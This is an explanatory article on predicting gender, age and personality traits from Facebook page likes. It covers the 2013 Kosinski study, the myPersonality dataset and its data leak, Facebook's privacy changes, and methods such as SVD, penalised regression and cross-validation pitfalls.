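# Inferring gender, age and personality from Facebook likes: accuracy and privacy risk

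## What is predicted, and from which data

A statistical model uses the list of public pages a person has liked on Facebook to estimate attributes the list does not state, such as gender, age or personality. Simple models predict gender well, age fairly well and personality weakly.

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) reported the best-known figures. Given one man and one woman, its model could tell which was which 93% of the time. Its age predictions correlated with users' actual ages at 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. For personality, the best correlation was 0.43, and three of the five traits were at 0.30 or below. Later research has found similar figures for personality. A meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial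 intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five traits, using many kinds of social media data.

The gender figure, 0.93, is an AUC (area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, and guessing gives 0.5. Because the figure describes pairs of people, it does not mean that the model labels 93% of individuals correctly, although the paper's wording, "correctly classified in 93% of cases", suggests this.

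Age and personality scores are numerical, so a correlation (r) measures how accurately they are predicted. It shows how closely predicted and measured values move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). At 0.75, users with higher predicted ages are mostly older, but at 0.30 many people with a high predicted score have a low measured one.

### What a page like records

A page like is a recorded click with which a Facebook user endorses a public page, such as one for a band, a brand or a cause. Almost anything can have a page. The likes that Kosinski and colleagues found informative included "Harley Davidson", "The Colbert Report", "Thunderstorms" and "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps". A like records that the user liked the page, but not why or how strongly.

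A like is a trace of behaviour, similar to a line on a credit card statement or an entry in a browsing history. Kosinski and colleagues write that a person's likes of musicians give much the same information as a log of the songs that person plays. Personality researchers call such traces "behavioural residue", and the 2018 review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* applies the term to browsing histories.

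Inferring personality from indirect evidence is older than social media. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes an experiment by Gosling and colleagues in which observers looked round offices while the occupants were out and then rated the occupants' personalities. Neat offices were associated with conscientiousness, and distinctive ones with openness to new experience.

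Each Facebook page attracts users with a slightly different average profile. In the 2013 data, users who liked "Hello Kitty" tended to score high on openness and low on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and were a little younger than average. One such like reveals very little about the person who clicked it, so a model combines many likes to make a prediction.

### The Big Five, and where the "true" score comes from

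Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, known as the Big Five or the Five Factor Model. Each trait is a scale, and most people score near the middle.

- Openness: curiosity, imagination and a taste for new ideas, art and experiences.
- Conscientiousness: orderliness, self-discipline and follow-through.
- Extraversion: sociability, energy and ease in company.
- Agreeableness: warmth, trust and readiness to cooperate.
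- Neuroticism: a tendency to worry, low mood and irritation. Some papers, the 2013 study among them, reverse this scale and call it emotional stability.

Personality traits such as agreeableness can't be measured directly, whereas age can be calculated from a date of birth. Researchers therefore use a questionnaire in which people rate how well short statements describe them, and treat the resulting score as the true value. Kosinski and colleagues used 20 statements, four per trait, from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of such statements.

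A model that "predicts openness" predicts what people reported about themselves on a short questionnaire. A colleague might rate the same person differently, and the person might answer differently on another day. When the same people took the questionnaire twice, their openness scores correlated at only 0.50.

### myPersonality

The questionnaire answers and the likes came from myPersonality, a Facebook app through which volunteers took personality tests and saw their results. David Stillwell built it in the summer of 2007, meaning to share it with his 50 Facebook friends. According to the *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015), friends of friends joined in, and soon thousands of people were taking part every day. Michal Kosinski joined the project in 2009. By the time the two closed the app in 2012, because they lacked the time to maintain it, six million people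 had taken one of its questionnaires.

About 40% of the people who took the personality quiz on Facebook also agreed to donate data from their profiles. They had to accept a consent statement and then confirm in a window that Facebook displayed, and the app recorded nothing about their friends. The Psychometrics Centre at Cambridge, which housed the project, argues that volunteers had good reason to answer honestly because their only reward was feedback on their own results. That is plausible, but everyone in the data chose both to take the quiz and to share their profile, so they are not typical of the public.

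After the app closed, Stillwell and Kosinski continued to share anonymised samples of its data with other academics. They stopped in April 2018, citing the burden of vetting projects and complying with regulations. That month they learned that a professor with access had left login details in a public file on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Vice reported that intimate data on three million users had been available online for four years.

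Facebook suspended myPersonality on April 7, 2018 and banned it that August. According to Fortune (2018), Facebook said the app's creators had refused to cooperate with an audit and had not protected the data adequately, which Stillwell disputed. Fortune also reported that myPersonality had no direct connection to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of that year's scandal, but had inspired a similar app that did.

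### The 2013 sample and its labels

For the 2013 study, Kosinski, Stillwell and Thore Graepel of Microsoft Research used data from 58,466 myPersonality volunteers in the United States, covering 55,814 different likes. The paper discloses that Stillwell earned revenue from the app. The volunteers' average age was 25.6, and 62% were women. They had a median of 68 likes each, but a minority with many more raised the average to 170.

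To fit and test a model, the researchers needed a known answer, or label, for each person. The labels came from several sources, and the number of people with a label varied enormously.

| Attribute | Where the label came from | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Facebook profile | 57,505 |
| Big Five | 20-item questionnaire | 54,373 |
| Age | Facebook profile | 52,700 |
| Single or in a relationship | Facebook profile | 46,027 |
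| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | 18,833 |
| Size and density of friend network | Facebook profile | 17,601 |
| Liberal or conservative | Facebook profile | 9,752 |
| Ethnic origin | Inspection of profile pictures | 7,000 |
| Satisfaction with life | Questionnaire | 2,340 |
| Intelligence | Raven's matrices, a test of visual puzzles | 1,350 |
| Smoking | Online survey | 1,211 |
| Drinking | Online survey | 1,196 |
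| Drug use | Online survey | 856 |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | Online survey | 766 |

The labels differ in quality as well as number. Gender and age come from users' own profiles and are mostly reliable. Ethnic origin was judged from photographs. For sexual orientation, the researchers used the profile field "Interested in" and counted users interested only in their own sex as homosexual, which gave 4.3% of the men and 2.4% of the women. The model therefore learned to predict orientation only from users who were willing to fill in that field.

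### Recorded data and predicted data

Kosinski and colleagues distinguish recorded data from information that can be statistically predicted from it. A birthday in a profile is recorded data, while an age that a model works out from likes is a prediction, or inferred attribute. A model can predict the age even of someone who deliberately left the birthday blank. It learns how likes relate to age from volunteers who disclosed both, and anyone who has the model can apply it to people who disclosed only their likes.

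In an example from outside Facebook, a large American retailer used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them matching offers. No customer had told the retailer she was pregnant. Some customers might welcome vouchers for prenatal vitamins, but the vouchers might also lead an unmarried woman's family to believe she was pregnant, whether or not the prediction was right.

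The model relied on popular pages that were only moderately informative about sexual orientation, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page such as "Being Gay". Personality data is rarely recorded, since Facebook profiles have no field for traits like conscientiousness and only people who have taken a test have a score. For almost everyone else, a personality score can only be a prediction.

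### Who can see likes in 2026

When the study appeared, likes were public by default, which Kosinski and colleagues noted was unusual. Anyone could look up a stranger's likes, whereas banks hold purchase records and browser companies hold browsing records. Gender was public too, according to Facebook's July 2011 help page *Controlling How You Share*, so predicting it from likes revealed little on Facebook itself.

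Each user's settings determine what a stranger can see today. Tom's Guide's *How to hide Likes on Facebook* describes a menu, available only in a desktop browser, where users choose an audience for each category of liked pages, so they can hide music without changing the others. *The Complete Guide to Facebook Privacy Settings* (Kantra, 2024) explains that a separate setting covers both the people and the pages a user follows.

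Sources disagree about whether Facebook page likes are private by default. Stillwell and Kosinski write that Facebook made them private by default soon after their paper came out. In *How to Find Pages You Follow On Facebook*, a post on a privacy-software vendor's blog, Suleman (2024) writes that the categories of likes are public by default. Neither source is disinterested, but users who care can check the setting in the menu.

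Apps face much tighter limits than they did when myPersonality was running. In April 2018, Facebook's chief technology officer announced nine sets of restrictions (Schroepfer, 2018, *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*), and Facebook (2018) named likes among the sensitive permissions it was putting under extra protection. A year later, a rule aimed at apps like myPersonality said that apps "with minimal utility, such as personality quizzes" might no longer be allowed on the platform (O'Neil, 2019, *API Updates and Important Changes*).

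An app can still see every page a user has liked if the user grants permission and the app passes a review by Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta lists two acceptable purposes: personalising the app's content, as dating and music apps do, and letting parents monitor children under 18. Scoring a user's personality is not on the list, though a dating app's developer could argue that doing so to choose matches counts as personalising. Such an app receives more detail than the 2013 data contained, since Meta's *User Likes* specifies the time of each like along with the page.

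Interests can also be collected through pages. An app that works for a page's owner can read the names and profile pictures of the page's followers. This gives one interest shared by many people, while a user's own permission gives many interests of one person. To build a table like the one from 2013, an outsider would need access to many pages or permission from many users.

Meta already uses likes to make more modest predictions. According to its *Facebook Pages You May Like AI system*, updated in February 2026, the company estimates how likely a user is to like a page partly from how similar it is to pages the user has liked before.

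Facebook is moving from likes to follows. In January 2021 it removed the like button from its redesigned public pages and showed only followers there, according to Reuters' *Facebook drops 'likes' button from public pages* (2021). Meta scheduled its "page fans" statistics to end on November 15, 2025 (Meta, 2025), and the like button to disappear from outside websites on February 10, 2026 (Meta, *Like Button for the Web*). Repeating the 2013 study on new users would probably require using follows, or a mixture of likes and follows.

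### The order of the work

Kosinski and colleagues first arranged the likes in a table, the user–like matrix, with one row per person and one column per page. A cell holds 1 if the person liked the page and 0 otherwise. Tens of thousands of columns are too many for a simple model to handle well, so they compressed the table with singular value decomposition (SVD). This replaced the like columns with 100 numbers per person while keeping most of the shared pattern in the likes.

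Those 100 numbers, called dimensions, became the inputs to a regression, which weights each one and adds them up. Linear regression turns the sum into a quantity such as age or an openness score, and logistic regression turns it into the probability that a user belongs to one of two classes, such as male or female. The researchers tested each model by cross-validation. They split the users into ten groups, fitted the model on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been predicted once. The AUC and r values come from this test. The last step is to interpret the results, including how much a correlation of 0.43 across thousands of people can reveal about any one of them.

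## Reducing thousands of likes to a few dozen dimensions

### The raw table

*Mining Big Data to Extract Patterns and Predict Real-Life Outcomes* (Kosinski, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is a tutorial with code and a sample of Facebook likes, published so that other psychologists could practise on real data. Omelianenko (2017), in *Applying Deep Machine Learning for psycho-demographic profiling of Internet users*, counted 110,728 American users, 1,580,284 pages and 10,612,326 likes in the sample. Its user–like matrix has 175 billion cells, only 0.006% of which hold a 1. The likes come as a list of pairs of user and page IDs rather than as a full matrix, and the software treats every pair missing from the list as a zero. A zero may mean that the user dislikes the page or has never come across it.

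The table's shape causes more trouble than its size, because it has 14 times as many pages as people. A regression on the raw table would need a weight for every page, so it could match the known answers perfectly and still do badly on new people, which is called overfitting. At least half of the pages in the sample have exactly one liker. If that person is a woman of 40, the regression can give the page a weight that pushes towards "female" or "about 40", which improves the prediction only for her.

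The table that Kosinski and colleagues used in 2013 had slightly more users than pages, and its 10 million likes filled roughly 0.3% of the cells. Some traits were known for far fewer users, though. To predict whether a user's parents had stayed together, the researchers had 55,814 pages but only 766 people. *Enhancing Transparency* reports similarly sparse data in a larger myPersonality sample of 164,883 Americans, where the average user had liked under 0.5% of the pages.

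*Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016) repeated the 2013 procedure on those users, including the compression to 100 dimensions.

### Trimming, and who it leaves out

Before compressing the table, researchers usually drop pages with few likers and users with few likes. Each removal can leave other pages or users with too few likes, so they have to repeat both steps until all the remaining pages and users meet the chosen minimums. Following the tutorial's advice, Omelianenko kept pages with at least 150 likers and users with at least 50 likes.

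| | Before trimming | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 110,728 | 19,742 |
| Pages | 1,580,284 | 8,523 |
| Likes | 10,612,326 | 3,817,840 |
| Cells holding a 1 | 0.006% | 2.269% |
| Median likes per user | 22 | 106 |
| Most likes by one user | 7,973 | 2,487 |
| Median likers per page | 1 | 290 |
| Most likers of one page | 19,998 | 8,445 |

Trimming removed 99.5% of the pages but only 64% of the likes, because most pages had very few. It also removed 90,986 users, or 82% of the sample. The median user had liked 22 pages, so more than half of the sample started below the minimum of 50.

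The remaining users like unusually many pages. Omelianenko also tried looser minimums of 20 likers per page and 2 likes per user, and the predictions got worse. The extra rare pages may explain some of that, but the looser table also includes people with only a handful of likes, whose traits are hard to predict by any method. A score from a heavily trimmed table therefore probably overstates the method's accuracy for the average Facebook user.

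Stricter trimming also shrinks the training data. Bin Tareaf, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automatic Personality Prediction Using Facebook Like Categories*, raised the minimum number of likes per user step by step. At 250 likes they lost about 75% of their data, and their personality predictions got worse because the models had fewer people to learn from. When they held the number of people constant, a higher minimum improved the predictions.

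It is unclear which users and pages the 2013 study removed from its table. Clark and Provost (2015), in *Dimensionality Reduction via Matrix Factorization for Predictive Modeling*, write that it kept users with at least 20 likes and pages with at least 2 likers, but the 2013 paper describes results for people with between one and 700 likes. The study's median of 68 likes is three times the raw median in the tutorial sample, which suggests that there was some minimum, although the two samples differ in other ways. Later researchers have chosen different cut-offs, such as the minimum of 50 likes per user and 800 likers per page in *$1 Today or $2 Tomorrow?* (2017).

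### Singular value decomposition

Trimming still leaves 8,523 columns in the tutorial data. Many overlap, because people who like one page tend to like others of the same kind. Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman illustrate this in *Mining of Massive Datasets* with a small table of film ratings. Four users rate *Serenity* but not *Casablanca* or *Amelie*, and three other users do the reverse. Two numbers per person, one for each kind of taste, describe nearly everything in the table.

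SVD finds such patterns automatically. It splits the user–like matrix, M, into three smaller tables that give M back, approximately, when multiplied together:

M ≈ U S Vᵀ

- U has a row for each user and a column for each dimension. It shows how strongly each user's likes follow each pattern.
- S has one number for each dimension, its singular value, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. The dimensions run from the largest singular value to the smallest.
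- V has a row for each page and a column for each dimension, and holds the page's weight on each pattern. The raised T means that V lies on its side, so that its pages line up with the columns of M.

With every dimension included, the product equals M exactly. Researchers keep only the first k dimensions, and no other set of k dimensions can rebuild M with a smaller total squared error. The columns of U are at right angles to one another, as are the columns of V.

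Multiplying M by V gives U times S, which contains the users' scores. A user's score on a dimension is the sum of that dimension's weights for the pages the user has liked. Anyone who has V can therefore score a new person by adding up page weights, without running the decomposition again.

### A worked example

Suppose there are five users and four pages. Three users like pages A and B, one likes C and D, and the last likes only C.

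| User | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The singular values are 2.449, 1.618 and 0.618. Their squares are 6, 2.618 and 0.382, which add up to 9, the number of likes in the table. Keeping two dimensions therefore preserves 8.618 of the 9, or about 96%.

On the first dimension, pages A and B each have a weight of 0.707, and C and D have none. On the second, C has a weight of 0.851 and D of 0.526, and A and B have none. Adding up the weights of the pages each person liked gives the scores:

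| User | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.414 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.376 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.851 |

Users 4 and 5 fall on the same dimension because both like C. User 5 scores lower only because they have not liked D.

The rebuilt value of a cell is the user's score times the page's weight, summed over the dimensions. For user 5 and page D this gives 0.851 × 0.526, or about 0.45, although user 5 never liked D. The value, which is not a probability, reflects that the same users tend to like C and D in this table and that user 5 likes C. Recommendation systems use the same arithmetic to suggest items a customer has not tried, and Clark and Provost note that a technique based on SVD helped win the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings.

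A regression on the two dimensions can no longer distinguish page D from page C. If D were the page that indicated the attribute, the regression would give user 5 part of the credit for liking it.

### How many dimensions to keep

In 2013, Kosinski and colleagues kept 100 dimensions for most predictions. They kept only 30 for sexual orientation, drug use and whether a user's parents had stayed together, because they had fewer labelled users for these traits. With 766 users, a regression on 100 dimensions would have fewer than 8 users per weight, while one on 30 dimensions has about 25.

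According to Clark and Provost, the 2013 team chose 100 dimensions after plotting accuracy against the number of dimensions for a few attributes and seeing the curve flatten at around 100. Omelianenko made a similar plot for the tutorial data and chose 50, where accuracy was already close to its maximum for almost every attribute, though openness, extraversion and agreeableness gained slightly from more dimensions. *Psycho-Demographic Analysis of the Facebook Rainbow Campaign* (2016) also uses 50 dimensions, to predict who took part in the campaign. The AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for predictions from users' personality scores.

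The exact number of dimensions seems to matter little between 50 and 512. Omelianenko trained a small neural network on 50, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions, and its average scores across eight attributes were 51.6%, 52.8%, 51.3% and 50.4% respectively. This average is crude because it mixes AUCs with correlations.

Another method is to plot the singular values and stop where they level off. One can also keep enough dimensions to preserve a chosen share of the table's variation. In a study of websites selling counterfeit goods, cited by Clark and Provost, researchers kept enough to account for 99% of the variation.

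If a researcher tries ten different numbers of dimensions and reports the best accuracy on the same test users, some of the apparent gain will be luck. Choosing the number on one group of users and measuring accuracy on another avoids this problem. Clark and Provost surveyed research that used this kind of compression and found no paper that had chosen the number with such safeguards.

### Rotation makes dimensions easier to read

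Raw SVD dimensions can be hard to interpret because each one may give moderate weights to thousands of unrelated pages. Many researchers therefore rotate them, replacing them with new combinations of the same dimensions. The most common method, varimax, looks for a rotation in which each page has a large weight on only a few dimensions and each dimension has large weights for only a few pages. A researcher may then be able to recognise a dimension from its top pages as, say, country music or video games.

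Rotation does not change the predictions of a plain regression, because the rotated dimensions hold the same information and the regression can adjust its weights. The dimensions in the example above are already tidy, and turning them by 45 degrees would make them untidy. Users 1 to 3 would then score 1 on both new dimensions, and user 4 would score −0.97 on one and 0.97 on the other. A regression that gave the old first dimension a weight of 1 could give each new dimension a weight of 0.707 and make the same prediction for every user.

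Rotation makes it harder to reduce the number of dimensions. Raw dimensions come in order of size, so a researcher can go from 100 to 50 by deleting the last 50. Rotation removes that order, so the researcher has to go back to the raw dimensions, cut them to 50 and rotate again.

### Rare pages and heavy users

SVD ignores the attribute the researcher wants to predict. It keeps the patterns that account for the most likes, so a page with few likers has little influence on the result, however revealing it is. Trimming usually removes such pages before SVD is applied. The minimum of 150 likers in the tutorial data removes a page that 100 people liked, even if all 100 have the same sexual orientation or illness.

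Reducing likes to a few dozen dimensions makes little difference to predictions for most users, because few people like pages that strongly suggest a trait, as the 2013 results for sexual orientation showed. For the few who do, the reduced data can give a worse prediction than reading their list of likes.

Clark and Provost compare likes with images, where this kind of compression has long worked well. One like can reveal a good deal about a person, while the colour of one pixel reveals almost nothing about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, so blending thousands of likes together can lose more information.

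Another problem is that users with more likes have more influence on the dimensions, because SVD minimises squared error over the whole table. In the trimmed tutorial data, the most active user has 2,487 likes and the least active has 50, so the most active user has about 50 times as much influence.

Adding a sixth user who likes all four pages to the small example makes the first dimension mix two tastes that were previously separate. Pages C and D, which had no weight on that dimension, now have weights of 0.31 and 0.28. User 4, who shares no likes with users 1 to 3, moves from 0 to 0.59.

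The first dimension also partly measures how many pages a user has liked. The table of likes has no negative numbers, so SVD can always give every page a weight of zero or more on this dimension. Another like can then raise a user's score on it but never lower it.

Statisticians normally reduce this effect by subtracting each column's average before the decomposition. With likes, that turns nearly every zero into a small negative number, so the table can no longer be stored compactly. Clark and Provost calculated that their table would go from 35 million non-zero entries to 37 billion. Scaling every user's row to the same length is a partial remedy that keeps the table compact and stops heavy users from dominating.

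### Does compression improve predictions?

The 2013 paper does not compare predictions from its 100 dimensions with predictions from the likes themselves, so it does not show whether compression helped. Clark and Provost tested this on a later and larger version of the same data, with 211,018 users and 179,605 pages. They ran 21 two-class prediction tasks, with age and the personality traits split at a threshold, such as 30 years old.

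The alternative to compression was penalised regression on all the likes, which keeps every page but discourages large weights. With the software's standard penalty and 100 dimensions, the two methods did not differ significantly overall. Compression tended to help with attributes that were hard to predict and to hurt with those that were easy.

Clark and Provost then tuned the strength of the penalty for each task, on users outside the final test. The full table now did better on most tasks, by a median of 0.67 percentage points of AUC. To make the comparison fairer to compression, they also tuned the number of dimensions, from 2 to 2,000, and the full table led by a median of 0.90 points.

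The likely explanation is that compression and penalties both stop the regression from overfitting, but SVD discards information without using the labels. A penalized regression can still give a large weight to a rare page if that page is useful enough for predicting the attribute in question.

A gap of under one point is too small to undermine the 2013 findings, and Clark and Provost say they are not questioning them. It does mean that the use of SVD is not evidence of a model's accuracy. The result does not carry over to predicting age in years or a full-scale trait score, where compression tends to help.

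Compression also has benefits unrelated to accuracy. A researcher can run SVD once and reuse the same few dozen columns to predict every attribute. The reduced data is small enough for an ordinary regression on a laptop, which is useful in a tutorial.

### Topics, embeddings and page categories

The tutorial by Kosinski and colleagues covers a second form of compression, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), originally developed for text. LDA treats a person's likes as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of pages with probabilities attached. One user's likes might be 60% from a topic dominated by football clubs and 40% from one dominated by cookery pages. Each user's shares add up to 100%, so someone with many likes does not automatically get higher scores. The shares are also easier to explain than SVD scores, which can be negative.

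LDA is also less convenient than SVD because two runs can produce different topics. A researcher has to choose the number of topics in advance, since the topics from a 50-topic run are not the first 50 from a 100-topic run. On Facebook likes, LDA topics have predicted users' traits slightly less well than SVD dimensions.

*$1 Today or $2 Tomorrow?* also covers methods borrowed from language processing. One of them treats pages like words in a sentence and learns a short list of numbers for each page, so that pages with the same fans end up with similar numbers. A user's profile is the average of the numbers for the pages they have liked. Averaging, instead of summing as SVD does, removes most of the direct effect of liking many pages.

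Bin Tareaf and colleagues grouped likes by Facebook's own page categories instead of learned patterns. They took data on more than 700,000 myPersonality users and used a program to look up the category and subcategory of each liked page. They counted each user's likes in every category and converted the counts to shares, because someone with 30 likes for politics and 300 for sport may care less about politics than someone whose only 25 likes are all political. Using shares reduced the prediction error by about 5%.

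Categories have an advantage over trimming and SVD because a page with a single liker still counts towards its category. But they also merge pages with very different fans. In the 2013 data, liking "Wu-Tang Clan" was a strong sign that a man was heterosexual, and liking "Britney Spears" was a moderate sign that he was gay. A count of likes for musicians treats the two the same.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues report that their best model, which combined many small decision trees, predicted openness to within about 8% on average, and that errors across the five traits ranged from 8% to 15%. Guessing the average for everyone would also give a small error, because most people score near the middle of a personality scale. The researchers do not report that error or test SVD on the same users, so their results cannot show whether categories predict personality better than SVD, or how much they improve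 on guessing the average.

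## Fitting the regressions and testing them on unseen people

### From dimensions to a prediction

Once SVD has reduced a user's likes to a few dozen dimensions, predicting their age takes only multiplication and addition. Linear regression adds a constant, called the intercept, to the weighted sum of the dimensions:

predicted age = intercept + (w₁ × dimension 1) + (w₂ × dimension 2) + … + (w₁₀₀ × dimension 100)

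Kosinski and colleagues used this equation for age and, with different weights, for each of the five personality traits. For age, the software finds the weights that give the smallest sum of squared errors among users who gave their age. Because the errors are squared, one error of 20 years adds as much to the sum as four errors of 10 years.

For gender, logistic regression calculates the same kind of weighted sum, usually called z, and converts it to a probability:

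probability of being female = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probability is 0.5 when z is 0, and it approaches 1 as z rises and 0 as z falls. The software chooses the weights that make the genders in the users' profiles as probable as possible.

Here is an invented user with three dimensions. All the scores and weights are made up.

| | Intercept | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
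| User's score | – | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight for age | 24 | 2 | −6 | 5 |
| Weight for openness (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Weight for being female | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −1 |

The predicted age is 24 + 2.4 + 3 + 4 = 33.4 years, and predicted openness is 3.7 + 0.12 − 0.10 + 0.24 = 3.96. For gender, z is 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.7, which gives a 33% probability that the user is a woman.

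A one-point increase on dimension 3 adds five years to anyone's predicted age. Its effect on the predicted probability of being female depends on the user's starting probability. It would lower this user's probability from 33% to 15%, but for a user with a z of −4 the drop would only be from 1.8% to 0.7%.

Labelling users as male or female also requires a cut-off, such as 0.5. The AUC does not need one because it depends only on how the model ranks people.

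Each dimension is a sum of page weights, so a regression on dimensions also gives every page its own weight. Suppose a page has weights of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03 on the three dimensions. Liking it adds 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.25 years to a user's predicted age. The regression estimates only four numbers for age, but those four numbers determine the weights of thousands of pages.

### Penalised regression on the likes themselves

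A regression can also estimate a separate weight for each page, without SVD, as long as something stops it from overfitting. Penalised regression does this by adding a charge for large weights to the total that the software minimises. The two common versions are:

- LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator): sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the absolute weights
- Ridge: sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the squared weights

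The researcher sets λ, which controls how strongly the regression penalizes large weights. LASSO sets most weights to exactly zero, while ridge shrinks them but almost never to zero.

Suppose λ is 30 and a page has one liker, who is 10 years older than the rest of the model predicts. If the other weights stay fixed, a weight of 10 would remove that error. Under LASSO, the penalty for any nonzero weight exceeds the improvement in fit, so the page gets a weight of 0. Ridge gives it 0.32. If the page instead has 100 likers who are on average 10 years older than predicted, LASSO gives it 9.85 and ridge 7.69. LASSO therefore drops pages with little evidence and barely shrinks the weights of pages with a lot.

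In the master's thesis *Predicting Personality Traits from Social Media Footprints*, Mrutzek (2018) applied LASSO to data on 10,000 myPersonality users and 93,871 pages. The best model for extraversion kept about 453 pages, or 0.5%, and its predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at about 0.35. When several pages have similar fans, LASSO tends to keep the most predictive one and drop the others, so a page missing from the final list may still be related to the trait.

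The best-known use of LASSO on likes is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), which reports an average correlation of 0.56 for 86,220 volunteers. That is much higher than the 2013 figures, but LASSO may not be the reason. The volunteers answered 100 questions instead of 20, which makes their scores less noisy and so easier to predict. They also had an average of 227 likes each, according to Mrutzek.

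In *Matrix-Factorization-Based Dimensionality Reduction in the Predictive Modeling Process*, Clark and Provost (2016) compared ridge and LASSO on 21 two-class tasks using Facebook likes. Ridge on the full table had an average AUC of 0.745, against 0.720 for LASSO. The gap was smaller for gender, at 0.951 against 0.944. Because likes are so sparse, a model that keeps only a few hundred pages may have almost no data on many people.

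### Ten-fold cross-validation

A regression always looks better on the people used to fit it than on anyone else, because some of its weights reflect accidents in that group. Cross-validation avoids this. For the 57,505 users with a known gender in the 2013 data, the ten-fold version works like this:

1. Shuffle the users and divide them into ten groups of about 5,750.
2. Set group 1 aside and fit the regression to the other nine groups, about 51,750 people.
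3. Use the resulting weights to predict the gender of everyone in group 1.
4. Compare those predictions with the genders in the users' profiles and calculate the AUC.
5. Repeat with group 2 set aside, then group 3, and so on up to group 10.
6. Average the ten AUCs.

This produces ten slightly different sets of weights. To get a model for use on other people, a researcher normally discards all ten and fits the regression once more to everyone in the dataset. The average AUC estimates how well that final model will do, and is usually slightly low because each of the ten models was fitted to 10% less data.

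The estimate is less stable for attributes with few labeled people. For parental separation, each test group had only about 77 people, so a few unusual ones could noticeably change the group's score.

### Faults that inflate the result

Cross-validation gives a fair estimate only if the test people had no influence on the model. Researchers can easily fit the regression weights without them. The test people more often influence the model through decisions that researchers make before or after fitting.

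When the number of dimensions is chosen by accuracy on the test people, the best score is partly luck, especially in small samples. Chance moves a correlation by about 0.02 with 1,350 people, as for intelligence in the 2013 study, but by less than 0.004 with 54,373, as for personality. Luck probably added almost nothing to the study's accuracy with 100 dimensions, because accuracy barely changed around that number and most of the samples were large.

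A paper's reported accuracy is suspect if it is the highest from several settings and was not confirmed on a further group of people. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem by choosing the settings using only the nine fitting groups. Clark and Provost divided those nine groups into three parts and used them to try 20 combinations of penalty and number of dimensions. They then refitted the model to all nine groups with the best combination and tested it on the tenth. Repeating this for each of the ten groups takes 600 trial fits per attribute, plus ten final ones. *Enhancing Transparency* used a similar procedure to set its penalty.

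If researchers compute the SVD on everyone before setting aside the test people, the test people's likes help to define the dimensions, even though their ages and genders play no part. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows with simulations that such steps can bias the score considerably, in either direction. Many statisticians had thought them harmless, and the paper points out that a leading textbook allows researchers to filter their inputs on the full sample as long as they ignore the labels. Moscovich and Rosset also reviewed 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation, and found that seven had processed the whole dataset first.

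The correct order is to trim the table and compute the SVD on the nine fitting groups, fit the regression to their dimensions, and then use the same page weights to score the tenth group. If a paper's methods section describes one SVD of all users before mentioning folds, the tenth group was wrongly included in the SVD. The diagram in the 2013 paper shows this faulty order. Clark and Provost also computed the SVD first, but did so deliberately to use as much data as possible.

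With 58,466 users the effect is probably small, because leaving out a tenth of them would hardly change the 100 largest patterns in the table. Moscovich and Rosset are most concerned about small samples with many columns. They cite an earlier study of gene data in which computing a close relative of SVD on everyone made the scores too optimistic. Including everyone in the SVD is legitimate when the test imitates a company that already holds the likes of the people it wants to score, because that company can include them in its own SVD.

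Using the test users' labels to choose pages is a more serious error, which Moscovich and Rosset describe as well known but often repeated. Among 93,871 pages, some will appeal to extraverts in a given sample purely by chance. If a researcher picks those pages using all 10,000 users, the chance pattern will also appear in the test groups, because their data were used to choose the pages, but it will not appear in new users.

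A sudden jump in accuracy is a reason to check for leakage. After getting a correlation of 0.35 with LASSO, Mrutzek used a mixture of LASSO and ridge to select about 5,580 pages, then trained a support vector machine, a more flexible model, on them. The correlation rose to about 0.68 for a user with an average number of likes, and was 0.57 with only 15 likes. Mrutzek credits the more flexible model for the increase. It is unclear from the thesis whether the selection was repeated within each fold, so leakage is a possible but unproven explanation. These figures can't be relied on until someone repeats the test with the selection inside the folds.

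**Reporting only people with many likes.** A technically sound test can still mislead if heavy trimming removes light users. Kosinski and colleagues plot accuracy rising with the number of likes, but their curve comes from 500 users who each had at least 300 likes, more than four times the median. They gave the model between 1 and 300 randomly selected likes per person. Ten random likes from an enthusiast may not resemble the ten likes of someone who rarely clicks the button, so the low end of the curve may not describe light users well. Readers can check for this problem by comparing the minimum number of likes with the median before trimming. Reporting accuracy separately for light and heavy users is better still.

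### Does a more flexible model do better?

Linear and logistic regression cannot represent every relationship between likes and attributes, so several researchers have tried models with fewer restrictions. Clark and Provost tested random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The forests did worse than ridge, with an average AUC of 0.710 against 0.745 on the full table of likes, and 0.894 against 0.951 for gender.

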